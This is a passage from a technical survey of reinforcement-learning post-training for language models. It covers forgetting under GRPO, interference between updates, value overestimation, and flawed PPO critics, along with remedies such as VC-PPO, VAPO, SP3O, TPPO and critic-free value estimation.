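With eight responses to a problem, the chance that some are correct and others incorrect is 99 percent when the model's success rate is $p = 0.5$, but only 8 percent when $p = 0.99$. At first, the problems that the model solves about half the time supply most of the updates. Once it masters them, they contribute less, and harder problems supply most of the updates instead.

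The formula also shows how a model can lose a solution. If training on other problems lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance of a useful group rises to 57 percent, and the model can relearn the solution. If $p$ falls to 0.001, the chance is below 1 percent, so the model may never do so.

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether this changing order of data causes forgetting. They saved the responses with positive advantages from GRPO runs, then used SFT to train two copies of the base model on them, one in the original order and one in random order.

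They recorded the model's best success rate on each test problem to separate learning from forgetting. If its success rate on a problem starts at 20 percent, peaks at 70 and ends at 50, the attained gain is 50 points, the unrecovered loss is 20, and the net improvement is the remaining 30.

The original order produced a higher attained gain in all six combinations of models and tasks, but also more unrecovered loss. It gave a lower final pass@1 in four of the six and a lower pass@64 in five. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics.

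| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Unrecovered loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 23.1 | 54.0 | 9.6 |
| SFT on saved responses, original order | 23.2 | 51.9 | 7.9 |
| SFT on saved responses, random order | 26.0 | 59.4 | 3.6 |
| GRPO with replay of past successes | 25.5 | 62.7 | 3.4 |

A new copy of the base model, trained on saved successes in random order, did better than the model trained with GRPO. That resembles Nikishin and colleagues' finding that a new agent could learn from a failing agent's data. But the cause seems to be the reverse of primacy bias, with the latest data displacing the early data. In a coding experiment with Llama, models trained in random order and in the original order fitted the newest responses equally well, but the model trained in the original order became worse at fitting older ones.

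Both SFT copies learned from the same responses with the same settings, so the difference between them is good evidence that the order of the responses alone can cause forgetting. SFT in the original order only approximates reinforcement learning, though, because it ignores wrong responses and fixes the data in advance.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that also works during reinforcement learning. Shen, Milani and colleagues stored correct responses and added a small loss for imitating them, favoring problems with a low recent success rate. This raised pass@64 in all eight combinations of models and tasks, and pass@1 in seven. With Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, pass@1 rose from 34.4 to 41.3 percent.

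The effect was largest on Cryptarithm, a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in an addition problem. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving within about 150 steps because by then the model's responses to almost every problem were either all correct or all incorrect. Its pass@1 and pass@64 were both 31.8 percent, so the model solved some puzzles every time and the others never. With replay, pass@1 reached 58.6 percent.

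Reusing data therefore does not always create primacy bias. Here the model kept receiving new responses, and past successes had a weight of only 0.1. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so larger models might still forget less and need replay less.

### How learning one problem can harm another

The order of the data would matter much less if solving one problem never affected another. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, by several of the same researchers as the study of pretraining, describes how updates interfere. After one small update on a response $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of a response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by about

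$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients for the two responses are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their dot product is $1 - 2 = -1$. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an advantage of 1, one update that makes the first response more likely lowers the probability of the second by about 1 percent.

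In the paper's GRPO experiments, average accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. The model also gave lower probabilities to correct solutions that the base model had written. Across pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in these probabilities went with larger drops in pass@128. This correlation supports interference as an explanation, but entropy collapse could also produce it by concentrating probability on a few solutions.

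Qwen2.5-Math provides a more concrete example. The base model solved some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Language worked better on the training problems, and the model gradually stopped using code during GRPO. This hurt its performance on Minerva, a test of scientific and mathematical reasoning on which code had originally worked better.

Clipping offers little protection here because it limits probability changes only for responses in the training batch. The usual KL penalty is also weak, because it averages over the new policy's own choices and so gives little weight to behavior that policy has nearly dropped. Suppose the base model uses language 90 percent of the time and code 10 percent. Even if the new policy stops using code entirely, its divergence from the base model is only $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. Averaged over the base model's choices instead, the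 divergence is 0.37 when code use falls to 0.1 percent and 1.06 when it falls to one in a million.

The paper's remedy, SELF, uses this second form of the penalty and trains only on problems the model gets wrong when it always picks its most likely token. On Minerva, SELF raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@256 from 66.9 percent to 71.7, while GRPO lowered it to 60.7. Pass@1 was similar, at 30.4 percent for SELF and 29.4 for GRPO. With the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model, SELF reached 68.8 percent on pass@256, better than GRPO but below the base model's 70.7.

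### What a reset can restore in a language model

A control agent can recover from losing its weights because its replay buffer contains enough experience to rebuild them quickly. Fine-tuning data covers only a tiny part of what a language model learned in pretraining, so recovering from a full random reset would mean repeating pretraining. Resetting only the output layer, as SPR does in Atari, would still break the learned connection between the model's features and its vocabulary.

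Language-model trainers therefore have to return to earlier weights, which undoes only damage that occurred after those weights were saved. *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference model instead of the policy, and the NVIDIA researchers say this helped the model train repeatedly on the same problems without getting worse.

The closest equivalent to a full reset in control tasks is to return to the base model and train it on successes saved from the reinforcement learning run. SFT on responses in random order does this, and how well it worked depended on the task. On mathematics, it beat GRPO with both 3-billion-parameter models that Shen, Milani and colleagues tested. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, it reached a pass@1 of only 47.9 percent, compared with 93.4 percent for GRPO. The base model started at 6.5 percent on these puzzles, so most of the ability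 came from reinforcement learning, and one pass through the saved responses recovered only about half of it.

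## How learned value estimates go wrong

A network that can still learn will learn the wrong values if its training targets are wrong. In control RL, the best-known error of this kind is overestimation, in which a critic predicts higher returns than the agent can get. PPO critics for language models also make large errors, but mostly for other reasons, because PPO leaves out the step that causes overestimation.

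### How a maximum turns noise into bias

Q-learning trains a network to predict $Q(s,a)$, here the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterward. After the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches state $s'$, the target for the prediction is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The predictions contain errors, and the action with the highest prediction is often one whose error happens to be positive. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the predictions for them, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is correct on average, but the larger of the two is

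$$\max(X_1,X_2) = \frac{X_1+X_2}{2} + \frac{|X_1-X_2|}{2}$$

The first term averages 0. The second is never negative and averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. With ten equally good actions, the average maximum is 1.54.

Thrun and Schwartz described this effect in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (1993) and tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot received a reward of 1 at the goal, so no return could exceed 1. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more.

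Bootstrapping lets errors grow this large. The target for one state includes the predictions for the next, so it carries over their bias and adds more. If every state had two equally good actions with independent noise of the size above, each step back would add another 0.56 before discounting, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bias would build up to about 56.

Overestimation is larger for some states and actions than for others, so a worse action can end up with the highest estimated value. If all values were raised equally, the best action would still have the highest value and the overestimation would do no harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared a deep Q-learning agent's predictions with its actual returns in six Atari games. The predictions were consistently too high, and in two games with extreme overestimation, the agent's scores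 dropped when the overestimation began.

Double DQN reduces overestimation by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another, so an overestimate by the first does not automatically enter the training target. This made the predictions more accurate and raised scores on several games, which suggests that overestimation had been hurting performance. A decade later, *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in control algorithms.

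### Overestimation without an explicit maximum

Robot controllers produce continuous motor commands, so computing a maximum over possible actions is impractical. Many methods instead train a policy to produce the commands to which the critic assigns the highest values. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, under some basic assumptions, training a policy this way also causes overestimation. Training moves the policy toward actions whose values the critic overestimates. The critic's next training targets then include its estimates for those actions, so the error can reinforce itself.

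"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" reports that, on two simulated walking robots, the critic's average prediction was clearly higher than the average return over 1,000 episodes. The paper's algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions. This can make value estimates too low, but the policy tends to avoid actions whose values are underestimated, so those errors spread less than overestimates do.

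PPO's critic predicts $V(s)$, the average return over the tokens the policy would write. At $\lambda = 1$, its training target is the return of the response. If a model solves 17 × 24 in 60 percent of its attempts, 60 percent of the targets for that prompt are 1 and the rest are 0, so they average to the correct value, 0.6. PPO doesn't take a maximum or train the policy to maximize the critic's output, so no step favors the highest estimate.

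Leaving out the maximum matters more when the vocabulary is large. If 150,000 tokens were all equally good and their predictions had the noise described above, the highest prediction would average about 4.5. The real bias would be smaller, because few tokens make sense at any given point and the others usually have much lower values.

A weaker form of overestimation can still occur when $\lambda$ is below 1. A token's advantage then depends on the critic's predictions for later states, so the policy can shift toward states that the critic overrates. But PPO keeps collecting new responses that pass through those states, and their real rewards push the predictions back down.

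Measurements also suggest that overestimation is not the main problem. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model with PPO on the MATH problems. They made a Monte Carlo estimate of a partial solution's true value by having the model continue it 256 times and calculating the share of correct answers. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded, but it also gave low values to promising ones. Overestimation caused by a maximum would have pushed the errors mostly upward.

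### A critic copied from a reward model

One error that does occur in language models comes from the critic's starting weights. Yuan and colleagues observed it while training Qwen2.5-32B to write long solutions to competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after PPO training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

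The program that checked the answers did not score length, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that tokens earlier in the response tended to have more positive advantages. The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, so its predictions rose as a response grew, and GAE counted each rise as a positive prediction error. Earlier tokens have more of these rises after them, so their advantages are larger.

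An error in the advantages shortens responses only if it favors stopping over continuing, and bootstrapping can produce such an error. If every possible next token in a state received the same extra advantage, none would become more likely relative to the others on average, so positive advantages for early tokens do not fully explain why responses became shorter.

Suppose a model has an answer to a problem and can either stop or spend another 200 tokens checking its work. The answer is correct 60 percent of the time if it stops and 80 percent of the time if it checks. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect one earns 0. The critic's predicted reward for the unfinished response is too low, at 0.3, and rises by only 0.001 per token during the check.

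| | Stop now | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average advantage at $\lambda = 1$ | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Average advantage at $\lambda = 0.95$ | +0.3 | +0.02 |

At $\lambda = 1$, checking has the higher advantage because both choices are judged by the reward they eventually bring. At $\lambda = 0.95$, checking gets almost no credit for a reward 200 tokens later, so its estimated advantage depends mostly on the critic's slowly rising predictions. Stopping brings the real reward immediately, so it appears far better, and the model learns not to check.

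The error comes from the critic's copied weights, and bootstrapping passes it on to the policy. When Yuan and colleagues trained the critic before starting PPO, response length no longer collapsed, which is good evidence that the critic's starting weights contributed to the problem.

### How fast the final reward fades

Good starting weights do not keep a critic accurate, because the right values change as the policy improves. The critic has to learn these changes from its targets. In the common setup where the targets also come from GAE, the target for a state with $n$ tokens still to write is

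$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,V(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{n-1}R$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and a single reward $R$ at the end. The target is a weighted average of the critic's own later predictions and the real reward. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight on the reward falls from 0.6 percent at 100 steps before the end to about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000 steps, where the outcome has practically no direct effect on the target.

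The reward can still reach early tokens indirectly. The critic first learns better values near the end of the response. Those values then enter the targets for slightly earlier tokens, and the process repeats toward the start. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weights in the formula reach forward about 20 tokens on average, so information about the outcome moves back about that far each time the critic learns its targets.

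If the critic fitted its targets perfectly in every round of training, a state 1,000 tokens before the end would have received almost none of the reward signal after 30 rounds, about half after 50, and nearly all after 70. A state 8,000 tokens before the end would need about 400 rounds. The policy keeps changing during those rounds, so the values the critic eventually learns may be out of date.

These figures are only a rough guide. A real critic moves only part of the way toward its targets in each update, which slows learning. But it uses the same weights for every position, so learning that a certain kind of mistake near the end of one response leads to failure can immediately improve predictions for similar text elsewhere. Reward decay therefore makes early values unreliable and slow to learn, but not impossible to learn.

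Raising $\lambda$ to 1 removes the decay. Thrun and Schwartz suggested in 1993 that relying more on actual rewards and less on predicted ones would reduce overestimation, so the same change helps with two errors that have different causes.

### Critics that miss decisive steps

Even with $\lambda = 1$, a critic may miss the point where a solution goes wrong. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. To measure it, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and took 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses. At each point, they sampled 128 to 256 continuations to estimate the true chance of success.

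Most changes in the critic's predictions between neighboring points were close to zero, and some went in the opposite direction from the true chance of success. As training went on, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

Suppose a solution has an 80 percent chance of success until the model makes a mistake and a 10 percent chance afterward, and the final answer is wrong. With accurate values and $\lambda = 1$, the mistaken token has an advantage of −0.8, while the tokens after it have advantages of only −0.1. If the critic predicts 0.45 throughout, all these tokens have an advantage of −0.45, so the update penalizes the mistake too little and the harmless text after it too much.

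Part of the explanation is that the critic's squared error penalizes variation in its predictions within a response, because every token has the same target $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average over the response. Each error is then $v_t - R = (v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$. The deviations $v_t - \bar v$ sum to zero, so squaring the errors and averaging over the tokens eliminates the cross term and leaves the variance of the predictions plus the squared error of their average. For any given average, the loss is therefore smallest when the critic predicts the same value at every token.

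This pressure does harm only when the critic is trained on too few continuations of each partial solution, which is usually the case. A partial solution 500 tokens long will probably never occur again, so its only target is 0 or 1, even if its true chance of success is 10 percent. The critic can learn that chance only by generalizing from similar mistakes in other responses. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) implies this when it points out that tokens with the same observed reward can have different true values.

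### Flattening in a small maze

Li and colleagues found that value flattening in FrozenLake worsened as the grid grew. The agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. It can return to the same square in many episodes, so the targets for each square can include both successes and failures. Value flattening can therefore occur even when states recur, whereas long pieces of text usually occur only once.

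The experiment does not show that the variance term caused the flattening. A larger maze has more squares, and the training settings were the same, so the critic may have had too little experience of each square. The agent may also have reached the goal less often, leaving fewer successes to learn from.

Earlier work on control had also found that PPO-style critics can fit their targets without learning the true values. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) found that agents predicted their training targets well but the true returns much less well. A separate value function, fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy, reduced the noise in the policy gradient far more than the agent's own critic did. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) likewise report that critics in continuous control get stuck at poor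 solutions and fit actual returns poorly. Inaccurate critics are therefore a problem in both fields, although the two don't share the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum.

### Can critics tell a good step from a bad one?

Kazemnejad and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024. They gave the critic five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether it gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20 percent expected by chance.

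Yet the critic appeared well trained by a standard measure. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score this high just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent of the time. A critic that predicts each problem's success rate and ignores the response has an explained variance of 0.81.

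The critic's errors also grew toward the end of the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. By contrast, the bias that Yuan and colleagues found at the start of training was strongest at early tokens, so better starting weights would not necessarily correct the later errors.

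Wang and colleagues compared points along each response to test whether the critic's value at least moved in the same direction as the Monte Carlo estimate. It did so 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution. The Monte Carlo estimate of its chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

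Many steps hardly change the chance of success, so random error in the Monte Carlo estimates could determine the direction of the measured change and pull the accuracy toward 50 percent. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran a test that included only changes that were large compared with this error. They kept the policy fixed in that test, so the critic didn't have to follow a changing policy. The ordinary critic's accuracy was still only 51.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 49.6 to 52.7).

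These results agree closely with those of Li and colleagues, but the two papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent. The study by Kazemnejad and colleagues is independent and used a different model. Most reasoning steps in their data had little or no effect on the chance of success, so a nearly flat prediction is correct most of the time. The critic fails mainly at the few steps that decide the outcome.

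At $\lambda = 1$, a critic that misses those steps does not bias the average policy gradient, because it serves only as a baseline. But Li and colleagues show that its errors do not cancel exactly in a finite batch, so they add noise to each update. With several updates on the same batch, a wrong prediction can also change the sign of an advantage and therefore which of PPO's clipping limits applies. At lower values of $\lambda$, a flat critic can also bias the gradient, because its predictions do not reflect the effect of a good or bad step before the reward arrives.

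### A benchmark for value estimates

If a critic predicts nearly the same value throughout a response, it offers little more than the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more accurate a critic is than that average. Their State Value Estimation Benchmark contains about 5,000 partial solutions to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems. They estimated the true value of each partial solution from 20 continuations by Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they kept fixed while training only the critic.

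The table gives the average absolute error, so lower is better.

| | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Critic, on new data | 0.169 | 0.161 |
| Critic, on data it had trained on | 0.158 | 0.152 |

As a value estimate, the average reward of 40 responses had an error of 0.164. On new data, the critic did no better than this average when $\lambda$ was 0.95, and only slightly better when it was 1. Even on its training data, the critic was only slightly more accurate than the average. For most states, its prediction was very close to the group average. On science questions, the critic's error on new data was 0.220, compared with 0.215 for the average.

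Chen and colleagues conclude that PPO's critic degenerates to predicting the group average. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that critics distinguish successful responses from failed ones, because a critic can do that by telling easy problems from hard ones.

However, the benchmark makes critics look somewhat worse than they are. When the true chance of success is 50 percent, an estimate from only 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would appear to have an error of that size. The average of 40 responses is also a demanding comparison, since GRPO often uses far fewer. A critic that matches that average on new data has learned a good deal about how hard each problem is, even if it has learned little about individual steps.

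On the benchmark, raising $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 reduced the critic's error by only 0.006 to 0.008, so reward decay was not the main reason for the inaccurate values in this experiment. It could matter more in ordinary training, where the policy changes before the reward signal has reached the early tokens.

### Does response length explain an earlier result?

The evidence that a critic's starting weights can ruin training seems to contradict an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues (2023). They noted that a reward model is not an ideal starting point for a critic, because it judges whole responses and not individual steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese dialogue model with PPO and compared three critics. The first started as a copy of the reward model, the second started as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, and the third was trained to predict values before the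 policy began to change.

The choice mainly affected stability early in training and had no significant effect on where training converged. Zheng and colleagues still recommended training the critic first, because it made optimization steadier. Yuan and colleagues, who found a much larger effect, gave the same advice.

Response length could account for much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues allowed responses of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, while ordinary dialogue needs far fewer. In the idealized calculation above, with $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward signal takes about 10 rounds of critic training to travel back 200 tokens and about 400 to travel back 8,000. A bad starting critic would therefore distort the policy's training for much longer in the mathematics experiments. Shortened responses also do more damage there, because the model needs room to work through a problem and check its answer.

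But the studies differ in other ways that could have hidden the problem in dialogue. Zheng and colleagues used a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its original responses, while Yuan and colleagues used none. The source of the reward also differed. In the dialogue experiments, a learned reward model scored the responses, and in the Chinese examples where its scores differed most from human judgments, it scored the longer response higher. When plain PPO training failed in the dialogue experiments, responses became longer. A reward that favors length could have offset the critic's bias toward stopping early.

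Value estimates may also go wrong on short responses, since a faulty critic could explain the very short PPO responses in one of Ahmadian and colleagues' RLHF experiments.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers could train the same model on the same problems with response limits of, for example, 500 and 8,000 tokens. At each limit, they would compare a critic copied from the reward model with a pretrained critic. The problems would have to be solvable within 500 tokens, and the reward and KL penalty would have to stay the same. If the copied critic harmed training only at the longer limit, length would be the likely explanation.

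## Repairing the critic or doing without it

A developer who finds that PPO's critic predicts the wrong values can repair the critic or, as GRPO does, replace it with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. Using the average avoids training a second large network and removes the critic's bias, but it gives every token in a response the same credit.

### What equal credit costs

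Giving every step equal credit still makes useful steps more likely over many samples, because they appear more often in successful responses than in failed ones. But it also adds noise, which grows with the number of steps that affect the outcome.

Suppose a response has $n$ steps. Let $V_t$ be the true chance of success before step $t$, and let $V_{n+1}$ be the final reward of 0 or 1. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the variance of the reward is the sum of the steps' average squared effects:

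$$p(1-p) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[(V_{t+1}-V_t)^2\right]$$

If a response succeeds with probability $p = 0.5$ and its 100 steps matter equally, each step typically changes the chance of success by 0.05. Every step is credited with the reward minus the group average, which is about ±0.5. This credit is ten times as large as the step's own effect and mostly reflects the other 99 steps. With 10 equally important steps, the typical effect is 0.16. The number of responses needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of the effect, so 100 steps require about ten times as many responses as 10.

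At $\lambda = 1$, even a perfect critic solves only part of this problem. The advantage is then $R - V_t$, which removes the randomness of earlier steps but keeps the randomness of later ones. If all steps matter equally, this removes about half the variance on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of responses would. Removing the later randomness too requires a lower $\lambda$, which exposes the policy to the critic's errors.

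Equal credit can do the most harm to agents that act over many turns. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 2048, a sliding-tile game that can last hundreds of turns. They warn that giving every turn the same advantage can easily make the model collapse. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that groups also slow training, because it has to wait for the slowest response in each group.

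### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λs

Yuan and colleagues combined their two repairs in value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), which pretrains the critic and uses a $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic but a lower $\lambda$ for the policy.

VC-PPO reportedly raised accuracy on AIME, the competition mathematics test, from 5.6 to 49.0 percent, but the lower score comes from runs with a context of 8,000 tokens and the higher one from a run with 16,000. At 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6 percent, GRPO 35.8 and VC-PPO 41.9.

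VC-PPO scored 29.4 percent without separate $\lambda$s for the policy and the critic. The paper lists the same score for $\lambda = 1$ in both networks, so the comparison appears to show the benefit of lowering $\lambda$ for the policy, not of raising it for the critic. With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, VC-PPO scored highest when the policy's $\lambda$ was 0.99 (41.9 percent) or 0.95 (41.3 percent), and dropped to 34.3 percent at 0.9.

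Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6 percent with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 percent with 100 and 25.1 percent with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfit in the longest run.

They also argue that using any critic with a different $\lambda$ from the policy's adds no bias to the policy update. But their derivation removes only the critic's prediction for the current state, which acts as a baseline. When the policy's $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's predictions for later states remain in the advantage and can still bias it. The results suggest that the reduction in noise was worth that bias in these runs.

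The best $\lambda$ may be extremely close to 1. Venkatraman and colleagues compared 1 with 0.999888 on reasoning puzzles with sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. The lower value still passes about 40 percent of the final reward directly to the first token of a full-length response, and it clearly improved training. Comparing only 0.95 and 1 would not reveal this improvement.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

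$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

Setting λ in generalized advantage estimation to 1 − 1/(0.05 × response length in tokens) gives 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.9975 for 8,000. The effective horizon is then about 5 percent of the response, whatever its length. The final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is only about two in a billion, so advantage estimates for early tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic.

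VAPO combines this change with six others. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B and removed one change at a time.

| Removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| Critic pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$s | 33 |
| Length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra loss for imitating correct responses | 54 |
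| Several responses per prompt | 55 |

The critic repairs mattered most. The full method gained 55 points over plain PPO, which scored 5 percent, but the seven losses in the table add up to 123 points. The changes therefore depend heavily on one another, and the gain can't be divided among them using the table. Three repeated runs of the full method all peaked at 60 to 61 percent.

*VAPO* also compares its score with the 50 percent previously reported for DAPO, a critic-free method. VAPO matched DAPO's score in 60 percent as many steps, but each step also included training a critic, and DAPO does not use the imitation loss.

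VAPO had no clear advantage over plain PPO when Wang and colleagues trained smaller models. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, VAPO averaged 32.0 percent on Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 34.6 percent for PPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO averaged 37.6 percent and PPO 37.5 percent. Settings chosen for a 32-billion-parameter model may not suit smaller ones.

### Training the critic on fewer tokens

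Li and colleagues developed sparse PPO, or SP3O, to counter the flat predictions they had found within responses. It applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30, 60 and 90 percent of the way through a response. Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95 percent. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and these values are used to compute the policy's advantages.

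Compared with PPO, SP3O reduced the critic's squared error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at the three points. The error is calculated after subtracting each response's average, so it measures how well the critic follows changes within a response. These figures come from the positions where the critic was trained, and it may have improved less at the positions between them.

SP3O's policy also did better than PPO's. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 8.0 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.0 with Qwen3-8B-Base. On six tests of other kinds of reasoning, the gains were 7.3 and 2.0 points.

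The theory behind SP3O does not fully explain which versions worked. Training rewards were similar with three, four or eight points, but 16 or 64 points lowered them toward PPO's. This fits the idea that too many targets flatten the predictions. But three randomly placed points gave a mathematics score of 36.6 percent, below PPO's 37.6, while points in fixed positions gave 44.7 or 45.6, depending on where they were placed.

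Random placement reduces the number of targets just as much. If the positions are independent, the two closest are on average an eighth of the response apart, which is hundreds of tokens in a long solution. So neither fewer targets nor wider spacing can explain the whole benefit. Adding a point 95 percent of the way through the response, to cover its end, also raised accuracy from 44.1 to 45.6 percent and made the responses far less repetitive.

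### Predicting changes instead of values

Wang and colleagues changed what the critic predicts. An ordinary critic estimates each value separately, although neighboring values are closely related. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the policy stays fixed, Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

$$\log\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}} - \log\frac{V_t}{1-V_t} = \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

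The right side compares how often token $a_t$ comes next in responses that will succeed and in those that will fail. Suppose the chance of solving 17 × 24 is 60 percent, which is odds of 1.5. A token that is twice as common in successful responses doubles the odds to 3, so the chance rises to 75 percent. A token that is ten times as common in failed responses cuts the odds from 1.5 to 0.15, so the chance falls to 13 percent.

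Their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), has the critic output one such change per token, then adds up the changes and converts the total into a probability. The critic trains on the same final outcomes as before, but with binary cross-entropy, a classification loss, instead of squared error.

With eight responses per prompt, TPPO raised average mathematics accuracy over PPO by 7.0 points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 on Qwen3-8B-Base. With one response per prompt, where GRPO has no group to compare, it gained 7.5 points on Qwen3-8B-Base. TPPO also improved coding with Qwen3.5-9B. The largest gain was on LiveCodeBench, where it scored 73.1 percent and PPO scored 57.6. The model had scored 61.9 before training, so part of that gap comes from the drop under PPO.

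TPPO's critic improved much less than these scores suggest. In the fixed-policy test, its predicted values moved in the right direction 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for an ordinary critic with the same loss.

During full training, the signs of TPPO's advantages agreed with those computed from Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. The bounded output of TPPO's critic may explain part of the difference. When rewards are 0 or 1 and $\lambda = 1$, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives the raw advantage $R - V$ the correct sign. An ordinary critic can predict 1.2, which makes the advantage of a correct response negative and so penalizes it.

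### Giving the critic information that the policy lacks

A critic is used only during training, so it can use information that will not be available when the model answers real questions. Venkatraman and colleagues trained what they call a privileged value function, a critic that sees either the correct answer or the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards.

At $\lambda = 1$, such information does not bias the policy if it is independent of the token being evaluated, given the text so far. For example, a critic evaluating an attempt at 17 × 24 can be given the correct answer, 408, but not whether the attempt will end in 408, because that depends on the tokens the policy chooses.

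The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku, with two or three seeds each. The privileged critic gave a higher final reward than an ordinary critic in all four experiments. It also beat the group average in the three experiments that included that comparison. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to work out much of the solution before it can judge a partly filled grid.

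Their other method, TETHER, mixes an ordinary critic's prediction with the average reward of the other responses in the group:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar R_{\text{others}} + \rho\,V$$

The weight $\rho$ (rho) starts at 0 and moves toward the value that would have best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. With a group average of 0.25, a critic prediction of 0.65 and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the baseline is 0.45. TETHER did better than the ordinary critic in all four tests. It did better than the group average on the puzzles and formal proofs, about as well on program prediction, and worse on Sudoku.

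### Estimating values without a critic

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates from continuations sampled at each intermediate step. These estimates are unbiased but noisy with few samples. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18.

Sampling these continuations also takes a lot of compute. If a response has $m$ evenly spaced steps and the method samples $K$ continuations from each, the continuations contain about $Km/2$ times as much text as the response. With 20 steps and eight continuations per step, that is about 80 times as much. If the steps stay the same length, doubling the response's length quadruples the extra text.

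Chen and colleagues reuse the group's existing responses instead. Their method, Numca, assigns the same value to partial solutions that contain the same numbers, and that value is the average final reward of the responses they belong to. For example, all attempts at 17 × 24 that have so far produced only 340 share a value. But once a response contains a set of numbers that no other response shares, its value is just its own final reward.

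Hista, the more general method, compares the language model's internal states to find the most similar partial responses, then averages their final rewards, giving closer matches more weight. The table shows the average error against values from 20 continuations by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The critic had already trained on the test data.

| Method | Number-heavy math | General math | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
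| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 |
| PPO's critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 |
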